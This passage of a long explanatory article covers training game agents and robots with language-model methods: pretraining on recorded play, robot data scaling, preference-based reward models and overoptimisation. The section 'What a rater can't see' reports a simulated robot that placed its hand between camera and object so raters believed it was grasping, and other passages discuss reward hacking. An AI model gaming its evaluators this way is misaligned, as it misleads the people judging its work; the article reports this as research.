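By a rough calculation, the algorithm had very few successful runs from the right-hand side to learn from. If 30% of all runs reached the right pad and 1% of those began on the right, then 0.3% of all runs were successes from the right-hand side. Half of all runs began there, so the success rate from that side was about 0.6%. A batch of 16 episodes contains about eight right-hand starts, so the algorithm would see one success from that side roughly every 20 updates at the beginning of training. Runs from the right-hand side that reached one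 of the other pads still scored higher than runs that reached none, so training may have reinforced going to the wrong pad. An agent that always succeeded from the left-hand side and never from the right would score 50%, not far above the 40% that the researchers observed.

This is a practical example of the tiny reference probability problem, since a high score for the missing route has no effect until the agent takes that route.

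To check that fine-tuning was responsible, Jelley and colleagues trained the base model directly against the same reward models. Its successful runs were more varied than the fine-tuned agent's, and it learned to go left and right more symmetrically, but it learned more slowly and finished with a lower success rate. Fine-tuning had therefore made the agent more reliable but removed variety that a later stage needed. When the target was the right pad, this loss cancelled the benefit of pretraining, and the pretrained and fine-tuned agent did worse than a network of the same size trained on the 300 trajectories alone. The researchers warn, however, that these results vary a lot from run to run.

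### Preference fine-tuning

They solved this by adding a stage they call preference fine-tuning between reward modeling and reinforcement learning. They used the reward model to score the runs it had been trained on, kept the top 20% (200 runs with the full training set), and trained the agent to imitate those. This stage needs no new labels or play, and it resembles one round of a language model method called Reinforced Self-Training.

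Preference fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improved results for both pads and with every reward model. Fine-tuning alone only partly aligned the agent, but it made successes common enough for reinforcement learning to build on. After both steps, using the reward models trained on all the comparisons, the agent reached the chosen pad, left or right, in nearly 100% of runs.

Why this fixed the right-hand starts is less clear. If only 1% of successful runs to the right pad began there, the 200 selected runs would have included about two of them. The agent probably learned to head for the right pad from the other 198, and applied this from starting points where it had hardly any examples. That could work on a small island where a character can see a route to the pad, but it would be less likely to work if the missing behaviour were a different skill, such as opening a door that none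 of the selected runs had opened.

The extra stage was also cheap compared with the others.

| Stage | Training material | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9,875 hours of play | 8 graphics processors, about 4 days |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300 trajectories | 4 processors, under an hour |
| Reward models | Up to 1,000 runs | 4 processors, a few hours for all models |
| Preference fine-tuning | Top 20% of those runs | 4 processors, under an hour |
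| Reinforcement learning | 9,600 new episodes | 1 machine, about a day for each training run |

A company training a chatbot can generate thousands of responses at once and is limited mostly by its hardware. Jelley and colleagues could run separate games on separate machines, but they couldn't speed up a game, so a ten-second run always took ten seconds. Any training stage that reduces the number of episodes needed is therefore more valuable for a game character than for a chatbot.

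### What a ten-second task can show

The experiment shows that all the stages can work together on a commercial game, with raw images as input and a full controller as output. It also shows specifically how one stage can damage the next, which a study of any single stage would have missed. How far the result generalizes depends on features of the task that Jelley and colleagues chose partly for ease of measurement.

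The most important limitation is that the preferences were synthetic, produced by a program that ranked the runs. Researchers usually learn a reward from human comparisons because nobody can write the reward down. Here, the program already contained the rule, so its output could have served as the reward directly. Using a known rule let the researchers measure the reward model's accuracy exactly. But the program's rankings were perfectly consistent, with no errors from fatigue, and depended only on the pad and the time. A designer who wants a character to play cautiously, or to be an entertaining opponent, would give noisier answers about qualities that are harder to see in a few frames. The estimate of under an hour of labelling applies to the simple rule and may be far too low for a preference about style.

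A clear target also leaves little room for reward hacking, which Jelley and colleagues describe as a common failure in this last stage. A character can't easily appear to reach a jumppad without reaching it. The experiment worked without a KL penalty, but this is weak evidence that agents can do without one when the reward is vaguer.

The task was also short, with at most 100 actions per episode, whereas the recorded trajectories average nearly 5,000 actions, or about eight minutes. REINFORCE gives every action in an episode the same credit, which is tolerable when the agent only has to cross one island. Over a whole match, good and bad moves would receive the same credit, and the algorithm would need many more episodes to tell them apart. Jelley and colleagues accept that more complex behaviour could make this stage too resource-intensive to be practical.

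The test also took place in one game, on one map, with one character, so it provides little evidence of generality, which is the main reason to pretrain on a large and varied dataset. Later projects have much broader data, such as the 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games collected for *NitroGen* (2026). Such collections could help reduce the method's need for a large amount of human play from the game in question, another limitation that Jelley and colleagues acknowledge. A studio that wants agents to test an unreleased game doesn't have two years of recordings. But broader pretraining data can't show whether a preference learned in one game would carry over to another.

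The discretised controls made the agent a closer match for a language model than many robots would be. Coarse steering is good enough for running across an island because the agent can correct its course a tenth of a second later. A robot inserting a plug may need finer movements, and a mistake may bend the pin before the robot can correct it.

### From experiment to position paper

In their 2024 abstract, Jelley and colleagues asked how the language model procedure could be applied to agents. In the revised abstract, dated 28 December 2025 and with Amos Storkey added as an author, they argue that agents should be trained like language models to become more general, robust and aligned, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept. The agent learned to follow the chosen preference, and there is some evidence that pretraining made it more robust, but the experiment did not test generality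 beyond the one map.

In the position paper, Jelley and colleagues also argue against a popular alternative, which is to put an existing language model in charge of the character. They say that language models "struggle to act in complex environments", and propose to borrow the training method instead of the model. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026) offers some support, citing tests from 2025 in which no model that handles both images and text could complete the first level of *Quake*, a shooter from 1996. The paper's own model learned by imitation and plays a range of 3D games in real time on a consumer graphics card. The *Quake* result covers only the models available then, and newer ones may do better. Speed is a more lasting objection, since a character that must make ten decisions a second can't wait for a large model to finish a long calculation.

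A rival position paper, *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that the main difficulty is the resources each action requires. It says that language model agents trained by reinforcement learning already do extremely well in games, mathematics and coding, where practice requires few resources, but that progress stalls where each action requires many. It proposes using a world model, a learned simulation in which the agent can practise before acting for real.

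If that diagnosis is right, *Bleeding Edge* is one of the easy cases. Jelley and colleagues could restart the game 9,600 times without breaking anything or needing a person to reposition the character. If a person needed one minute to reset the scene after each of 9,600 attempts by a physical robot, the resets alone would take 160 hours.

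## Pretraining on recorded text and on recorded action

Practice with a physical robot is slow, so engineers want the robot to learn as much as possible from recordings first. Language models get most of their knowledge from recorded text. Whether agents can get most of theirs from recorded action depends partly on why next-token prediction works so well for text.

Predicting the next token is one task, but doing it well takes many kinds of knowledge. The web contains translations, worked sums, chess commentary and repair manuals, and a model has to learn something about French, arithmetic, chess and plumbing to predict them all. The text often states the task too, since a question usually comes before its answer. A user can ask for a translation in ordinary words because the training text contained similar requests.

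Text also supplies its own labels, so nobody has to annotate it. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* explains that engineers can get many training examples from one passage by cutting it at different points and having the model predict what follows each cut.

Recorded action has some of these advantages. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, argue that to predict a player's next action, a model has to infer what the player wants, what else the player might do and how skilled the player is. But a log of button presses rarely records what the task was, and it applies to only one set of controls. The button that makes a character jump in one game may open a menu in another, and it has no equivalent in the controls of a robot arm.

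### Decision Transformer, Gato and Video PreTraining

Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied the language model architecture to recorded trajectories. Each step in its training sequences contains the reward still to come, the observation and the action. After training, engineers enter a high target reward, and the model outputs actions that went with such rewards in the recordings.

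Training a model to predict actions from a requested reward turns control into sequence prediction, but the model can favor actions that earned a high reward by luck. For example, a robot could snatch a cup, which earns a reward of 1 half the time and otherwise nothing, or lift it slowly for a certain 0.6. Only snatches earned a 1 in the recordings, so a model given a target reward of 1 would always snatch and average only 0.5.

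Decision Transformer learned one game or simulated task at a time. DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network of 1.2 billion parameters trained on about 600 tasks. DeepMind converted text, images, button presses and joint movements into one stream of tokens, and the network could caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Like the network in Liu and colleagues' case study, Gato learned control mostly from recordings of reinforcement learning agents. In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, jimchris (2026) calls Gato the first general-purpose decision-making agent but finds its performance on robots unimpressive.

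OpenAI's Video PreTraining, also from 2022, came closer to using the web as language models do. People had uploaded a great deal of *Minecraft* play, but the videos didn't show which keys the players had pressed. OpenAI paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys, and trained a network on about 2,000 hours of this to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting the action, because the later frames show its effect, such as an inventory screen opening. The researchers used this network to label 70,000 hours of video, then trained a policy on the result by behaviour cloning.

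A network can recover the key presses that produced a *Minecraft* video because everyone plays the game with the same kind of keyboard and mouse. A video of someone cooking wasn't produced by robot commands, so there are none for a network to recover.

### How recorded play scales

For language models, the loss falls along a predictable curve as engineers use more computing power, and there is a best way to divide that power between a larger model and more data. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of inputs the model processes in training, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly C = 6ND. A scaling law then gives the best choice of each for a given C:

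$$N_{\text{optimal}}\propto C^{a},\qquad D_{\text{optimal}}\propto C^{b},\qquad a+b=1$$

For language models, the best model size and the best amount of training data both grow roughly as the square root of computing power. With 100 times the computing power, the best model is about ten times as large and is trained on about ten times as much data.

Pearce and colleagues at Microsoft Research (ICML 2025) tested whether recorded action follows similar laws. Their main dataset was 8.6 years of human play on seven maps of *Bleeding Edge*, the game that Jelley and colleagues used. They trained transformers on behaviour cloning and on world modelling, in which the network predicts the next picture from earlier pictures and actions. In one design, a separate network turned each picture into 256 or 540 tokens. In another, which they used for behaviour cloning, a small image network compressed each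 picture into a single vector.

The table gives their fitted exponents. The last two columns show how much the model and the data should grow when computing power grows tenfold.

| Task and picture format | a (model) | b (data) | Model growth | Data growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World modelling, 256 tokens | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| World modelling, 540 tokens | 0.62 | 0.37 | 4.2 times | 2.3 times |
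| Behaviour cloning, 540 tokens | 0.32 | 0.68 | 2.1 times | 4.8 times |
| Behaviour cloning, one vector | 0.66 | 0.34 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |

Only the first row matches the language model rule. The result changes with the number of tokens per picture and with the task, even when the network and recordings are the same.

Pearce and colleagues attribute the effect of the task to how much feedback the network gets. Each moment of play consists of 540 picture tokens and 16 action tokens. A world model predicts the picture tokens, so it gets feedback on about 97% of the sequence, while behaviour cloning predicts only the action tokens, which make up the other 3%. Actions are also less specific than pictures, since a player may push the stick forward to chase an enemy, escape one or reach a checkpoint.

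They reproduced the effect with text by training small models on Shakespeare, one character at a time. When they scored only the last of every 16 characters, and only on which of two arbitrary groups it belonged to, the model exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.15. So the difference comes from the type of feedback, which is available at every token in text but only sparsely in recorded action.

The contrast between the two behaviour cloning rows is less certain. The models that used picture tokens were still improving when they reached the limit of the available computing power, so Pearce and colleagues estimated their exponents by a method that makes stronger assumptions. The same method gives 0.47 instead of 0.66 for the single-vector design, which would mean that data should grow slightly faster than the model, the opposite of the advice in the table's last row.

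They also tested whether a law could predict a larger training run. A world model with 894 million parameters, trained with ten times more compute than the runs used to fit the law, came close to the prediction. They did not run this test for behaviour cloning. On a smaller dataset of 14 days of people operating a robot arm, world models again followed power laws, and using more tokens per image again raised the model exponent.

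All these laws describe the loss, which matters only if a lower loss means better behaviour. Pearce and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments on Atari games and the dungeon game *NetHack*, and found correlations between loss and score stronger than −0.94 in every game. The demonstrators were highly skilled programs in simple environments. These conditions are much easier than those a robot would face in a kitchen, and the paper leaves open how far scaling laws can inform downstream performance.

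### Robot data and the 100,000-year gap

Scaling laws are useful only when there is enough data to scale up training. According to Construction Physics, the largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of good, accessible text was around 300 trillion. Robotics has no comparable public stock of data. Robot data traditionally comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while software records the camera images and the position of every joint. These recordings are specific to that robot's arms, cameras and grippers.

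Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at UC Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. By comparison, the largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, he writes, collecting a dataset the size of the one behind ChatGPT would take 100,000 years.

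The first number is easy to check. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which would take a billion hours to read at 250 words a minute, or about 114,000 years nonstop. The conclusion depends on two much less certain assumptions, that collection won't speed up and that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a language model needs of reading. Nobody knows whether the second is true. A minute of video contains far more raw data than the text a person reads in a minute, though much of that data is repetitive.

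Goldberg's own figures also show that hours are a poor measure. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from robots that sorted over 100 million packages. That is 22 times the largest teleoperation dataset in his estimate. But all of it comes from warehouse and postal work, so a robot can't learn to fold laundry from it.

Goldberg considers two other sources of training data and doubts both. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can model accurately, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is very hard. Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. Meanwhile, he wants companies to combine learning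 with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to do useful work and collect data as they do it.

### Levine on surrogate data

Roboticists call simulated runs, videos of people and recordings from handheld grippers surrogate data, because they stand in for data from the actual robot. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is the best-known sceptic of surrogate data.

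In the 2025 interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel asked Levine why robots can't learn in simulators when pilots do. Levine answered that a pilot knows the simulator is preparation for a real aircraft, while a model trained on a mixture of data has no such goal and learns the simulator as one more task, like someone playing a flight game to win. He added that a system can rehearse with experience it generates itself, but can't learn anything new about the world from it.

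Levine doesn't reject surrogate data altogether. He said that language model developers make good use of synthetic text because their models have already learned from a great deal of real text. He expects the same order to work for robots, with real data first and surrogates afterwards.

Levine also makes this case in an essay, *Sporks of AGI*. One commenter summarised the argument as saying that a model can transfer only what the surrogate and the real setting have in common, and that this overlap shrinks as models get better at telling the two apart. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but that removes information it needs to generalise. Another commenter objected that tennis players build most of their skill in drills and only then play strong opponents. If robots learn the same way, surrogates could supply most of their training, and they would need only a little real data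 at the end.

### Luo's case against copying language models

Luo Jianlan, chief scientist at the Chinese robotics company Agibot, disputes the comparison. In a 2026 interview (Cheng, *Robotics will not get its "GPT moment" by following LLMs*), he said few companies do anything he would call pretraining. Most train an existing open model on clean teleoperated demonstrations, which he regards as a later stage of training. He says true pretraining would need broad, messy data from many robots and places, including failures, corrections and recoveries, and that nobody has enough.

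He also denies that loss is a reliable guide. A falling loss means that a model fits its recordings better, but a robot can still fail when a shop rearranges its shelves. He would instead measure how much new data each additional site requires. The first 20 convenience stores might need a lot, but if the method works, the hundredth should need almost none.

But Luo is more optimistic than Goldberg about how much data is needed. He suggests that recordings from 10,000 homes, combined with other methods, might be enough for the world's households, which he puts at roughly 100 million for illustration. He says nobody can yet prove this right or wrong.

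Luo's objection to loss is the easiest to test, and some evidence now goes against it. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that a model's loss in predicting human hand movements strongly predicted how well a physical robot later performed. But those experiments were controlled, while Luo's claim is about robots working in changing environments, where nobody has published a comparable test. Goldberg, Levine and Luo all have companies that would benefit if real robots turned out to be the best source of data.

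### Video of human hands

The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes how *EgoScale* trained a vision-language-action model in three stages. It first pretrained the model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video, which people record with a camera on the head. The dataset includes estimated positions for 21 points on each hand. The second stage used a smaller dataset that matched people with robots, with about 50 hours of people wearing gloves, wrist trackers and wrist cameras arranged like the robot's, and about 4 hours of robot data. The last stage trained the model on the particular tasks.

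The robot's average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, an average of about nine percentage points for each doubling of the data. Average success was 54% higher than without pretraining. The loss fell in proportion to the logarithm of the hours, with no sign of levelling off.

These results weaken Goldberg's objection to video, although the recordings were much better suited to robots than YouTube videos are. One source for *EgoScale* was *EgoDex* (2025), a collection of 829 hours and 338,000 demonstrations in which the headset tracked every finger joint during recording, so nobody had to reconstruct the movements from flat video. *Dexterous Manipulation Data from Everyday Human Videos* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem by proposing a way to generate data for robot hands from ordinary video. If the method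 works at scale, much more of the video on the web would become usable for training robots.

The robot hand in *EgoScale* also had 22 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, and was built much like a human hand. The model showed large gains when transferred to a three-fingered hand, but the survey leaves open whether the method would work as well for hands that look nothing like a person's, such as the simple two-fingered grippers on many working robots.

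### Transfer between bodies

If a model can transfer skills from one robot to another, engineers can pool recordings that would be too small separately. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues treated people as another kind of robot. They started from Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a model already trained on many robots, and described human hand movements in the same format as gripper movements. They left gripper opening and closing out of the human data because it is hard to estimate from a hand, so the model had to learn it from robot data alone.

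For each task, the researchers recorded three to five hours of people doing something the robot data didn't cover, then fine-tuned the model on an equal mixture of human and robot data. In one test, the robot data showed eggs being put into cartons, but only the human video showed them being sorted by colour.

| Test, with the part that only human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
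|---|---|---|
| Tidying spices in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The researchers then repeated the experiment with models pretrained on less varied robot data. Human video didn't help models with no robot pretraining or only a quarter of the variety, but it helped substantially with three quarters or more. Adding data from other types of robot improved the transfer further. In the less trained models, the internal representations of human and robot data were separate, but they overlapped more as the robot data became more varied.

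This result, from a paper Levine co-wrote, is good evidence for his ordering. It seems to conflict with *EgoScale*, where human video came first and very little robot data was enough. The difference in the amount of human video may explain this. Kareer and colleagues used 14 hours for these tests, which is far too little to learn from without prior training, whereas *EgoScale* used over a thousand times as much. The robot hand in *EgoScale* was also more like a human hand. Nobody has yet compared the two orders on the same robot with the same amount of data.

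Recordings from the target robot still had a clear advantage over human video in one of three comparisons. Human video was nearly as useful for the eggs and the dresser, but for clearing the table, the model scored 25% with human video alone and 65% with the robot's own data. Recordings from a different robot arm helped with the table about as much as human video did.

### Half a million hours without robots

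Companies have since announced much larger datasets. Generalist AI says it trained its GEN-1 model from scratch on half a million hours of real-world data, and that it then needed only about one hour of robot data for each of its main results. The Robot Report reports the company's claims that GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on tasks where earlier models succeeded 64% of the time, and that it works about three times faster.

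*From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes how people wear pincers that record their movements as they do manual work, so this large dataset is mainly surrogate data in Levine's sense rather than robot data. However, the pincers resemble a robot's gripper more closely than bare hands do, and they record movement directly.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that a later model achieved 59% success on short tasks after a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its parameters. A language model does something similar when it copies the pattern of an example in its prompt. After a brief round of training on five minutes of data per task, the reported success rate was 83%.

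Xiaomi (2026) used handheld grippers to record 100,000 hours of data in more than 1,700 settings, then added over 7,200 hours from its own robots in real homes during a second stage of training. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, success in unfamiliar environments rose from about 25% to 75% as the company increased the training data, and extra data helped much more than a larger model. In Xiaomi's comparison on four new tasks, reported in ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), its model succeeded 75% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 40% of the time, with under ten hours of demonstrations per task.

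Dyna Robotics (2026) claims to have pretrained on the largest dataset, which contains over a million hours of egocentric video and no robot footage. The company says in its press release that more pretraining raised success on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%, with the later training data unchanged.

All of these results are company claims, and they can't be ranked because the tasks differ. They also support different conclusions. jimchris separates the claim that average scores rise with more data from the stronger claim that scale makes robots competent in situations unlike their training. Xiaomi's tests in unfamiliar environments are relevant to the stronger claim. GEN-1's 99% is relevant mainly to the claim about average scores, since the company trained the model further for each task.

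The next table converts the datasets to years of continuous recording, as Goldberg did.

| Dataset | Material | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperation set in Goldberg's estimate | Robots under remote control | about 9,000 | 1 |
| EgoScale | Head-camera video with hand positions | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| Video PreTraining | *Minecraft* play | 70,000 | 8 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, first stage | Handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
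| GEN-1 | Mainly wearable pincers | 500,000 | 57 |
| DYNA-2 | Head-camera video | 1 million | 114 |
| A vision-language model | Text and images, as human reading and viewing time | 876 million | 100,000 |

By this count, the gap shrank from a factor of 100,000 to about 900 within a year of Goldberg's article. Companies achieved most of that reduction by collecting data without robots, so the hours in the lower rows don't include the motor commands that Goldberg said were missing.

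Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims. Citing a company post, O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of a million-hour collection of egocentric video with head and hand tracking.

### Learning from the picture as well as the action

World models can also be trained on recordings that contain no robot commands. Pearce and colleagues' figures suggest that they might suit pretraining because a network that predicts pictures gets feedback on nearly all of its data, much as a language model does. Dyna Robotics trains its model to predict both the next frame and the next action, and says this teaches the model how objects move and touch.

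A good prediction of the next picture isn't necessarily useful for control. Levine points out that a model trying to predict everything in a video struggles to work out what is relevant. Luo wants a model that predicts the result of a particular action, so that a robot reaching for an egg near the edge of a table can compare several movements and reject the one that would knock the egg off. His group has released a model of this kind, Tau-0-WM, but he still thinks robots need a language model to break long jobs into steps.

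To make such comparisons, the model has to predict what the robot's own movements will do. Video of human hands can show that eggs roll and break, but not how hard a particular gripper squeezes when its motor receives a given command. Some of the training data therefore still has to come from the robot.

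## Reward models learned from human preferences

Chatbot training ends with a stage that uses people's comparisons between responses. Researchers used this method on simulated robots and Atari games before chatbots, and have since used it on embodied agents again. It is harder to use on robots because people see only part of a robot's behaviour, and each attempt takes time and can cause damage.

### From Atari games to chatbots

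*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks where people recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. While the agent practised, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. A reward model learned from their choices, and its scores served as the reward for training the agent with reinforcement learning. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept seeing the agent's latest behaviour.

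The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward model and assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs. They trained three copies of the model and asked raters about the pairs on which the copies disagreed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game *Enduro*, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because random driving rarely passes a car, while raters favoured any progress towards passing one. In *Qbert*, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because raters found the short clips confusing.

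Christiano and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand and got a less elegant flip, according to OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined comparisons with expert demonstrations, as chatbot training later did. Their agents beat agents trained by imitation alone in seven of nine games.

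Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019. They subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) recounts. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarisation in 2020, by which time researchers had stopped updating the reward model while the policy trained. Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions.

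Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons only at the beginning of training could go badly wrong. Their *Pong* agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. A fixed reward model is probably safer for a chatbot because the policy already writes fluently when RLHF begins, so the early comparisons cover responses similar to those it produces later. An agent that starts from random play soon behaves in ways its first raters never saw. Imitation learning reduces this difference, which is one reason to pretrain an agent by imitation before using a reward model.

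### Marking moments within a run

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) brought the method back to an embodied agent in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The agent moved around a simulated 3D house, where a person gave it instructions or asked it questions. It had first learned by behaviour cloning from recordings of pairs of people, in which one person gave tasks and the other carried them out.

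The researchers had raters watch one recording at a time, from the agent's viewpoint, and mark moments of progress or error. The raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. The researchers chose this over comparing whole runs because two five-minute episodes with different rooms, requests and conversations are hard to rank, and even runs that start identically can become too different to compare. They added that comparing runs is harder still with robots, because putting everything back after the robot has moved it can be difficult or tedious.

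Abramson and colleagues treated a positive mark between two moments as a preference for the later moment. This let them fit a utility U to the run so far with the Bradley-Terry formula and reward the agent for each change in it:

$$r_t=U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)$$

Picking up the right object earns a positive reward, and dropping it earns a negative one. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent therefore gains nothing by picking up and dropping the same object repeatedly, unless the model scores the end result higher.

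Training with live people would have been too slow, so the researchers recreated the rooms from recorded episodes and replayed the original instructions while the agent acted freely. But a recorded person can't answer a clarifying question.

In live tests, people judged the agent successful 89% of the time, which was 93% of the human success rate and significantly better than imitation alone. On a test of placing one object next to another, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate after further imitation had stopped helping. The improvements were larger for movement than for answering questions.

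The researchers also trained agents on programmed rewards for six test tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on people's own requests. This is better evidence for using human feedback than the jumppad experiment, because a program generated the preferences in that experiment.

A further experiment on building towers repeated the whole cycle of collecting feedback and retraining. The agent scored higher than people after the second round, but the two rounds required about 121,000 episodes of human interaction for a single task. Having raters judge individual moments may also make an agent short-sighted. If raters usually mark knocking down a tower as an error, the agent may be less likely to take down a crooked one and rebuild it.

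### Over-optimisation

A reward model imperfectly approximates people's judgement, and a policy trained against it for long enough starts to exploit its errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher score from the reward model means a lower true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation in language models. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They used these labels to train and test other reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against these smaller models and treated the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the true score.

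They used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the improvement R in the true score followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, for example, the true score peaks at d = 2, 1 point above where it started, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. By d = 4, all the improvement is gone. The reward model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score would not see the decline.

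Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance, whereas about 100 had been enough to learn the simple jumppad rule. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, since it didn't improve the true score at any distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The stand-in for human judgement had the same architecture as the models trained to copy it, so mistakes by real raters could produce a different curve.

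Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model but is still prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning also fits methods of this type, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true score.

### What a rater can't see

OpenAI's 2017 post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

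More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped, because the raters were wrong. Gao and colleagues' experiments can't reproduce this kind of failure, since their stand-in for human judgement received the whole response. People misjudge text too, for example when they approve a confident answer that is false. But they can reread the full answer and check it against other sources, whereas information missing from a video may be lost once the run ends.

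Some of what matters about a robot's behaviour can't be seen from any angle. The usual reward for the simulated robot tasks penalises large torques (twisting forces at the joints). Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because raters couldn't see torque on the screen. This was harmless in their simulator, but a physical robot that squeezes a glass too hard may look the same as one holding it safely, until the glass breaks.

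Reinforcement learning also needs far more practice by the agent than rating by people. Learning the backflip took less than an hour of human attention but about 70 hours of robot experience, which the simulator ran much faster than real time. A physical robot would need almost three days of continuous practice, plus time for someone to stand it up after each fall and repair any damage.

### Vision-language models as raters

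Much recent work tries to replace the human rater with a vision-language model, a network that takes in images or video together with text. In *RoboReward* (2026), Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained such models to score videos of a robot's attempts from 1 to 5. Public robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction the robot didn't fulfil, or by cutting the video short. When they trained their smaller model without these artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

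In a comparison of 22 models on 2,831 human-checked examples, the researchers' larger model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, but no model was reliable across all robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.40 on one set of recordings and 1.49 on another. Newer general models may do better.

Lee and colleagues then trained a physical robot arm on two tasks with different sources of reward. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

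| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human rater | 75% | 90% |

An automatic rater saves human time, but the robot learns little from each attempt if it only gets a score at the end. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, explain that such a score doesn't show whether the robot was getting closer to its goal, standing still or undoing its own work. Progress estimators instead score the robot throughout the attempt, as Abramson and colleagues' utility did.

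In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate a robot's progress on a task, using more than a million recordings of 21 types of robot. The model learned progress from expert demonstrations, where the researchers could assume that the robot moved steadily towards success. That assumption doesn't hold for failed attempts, so for those the model learned to predict which of two recordings was better. The comparisons needed no new human labels, because the researchers could pair a success with a failure, a recording with one of a different task, or a normal video with one that ran partly backwards.

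These comparisons greatly improved the model's rankings on unfamiliar scenes. On a scale where 1 means ranking failed, partial and successful attempts perfectly, a model trained on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

With Robometer as the reward, a physical robot improved from 20% to 85% success on one task in at most 45 minutes. With a RoboReward model, it reached 55%, partly because that model often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. Robometer also detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. Using such a reward model greatly reduces the time people spend rating attempts and should reduce the robot's practice time. However, the robot still has to make each attempt, someone has to reset the scene afterwards, and the model can assess only what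 the camera records.

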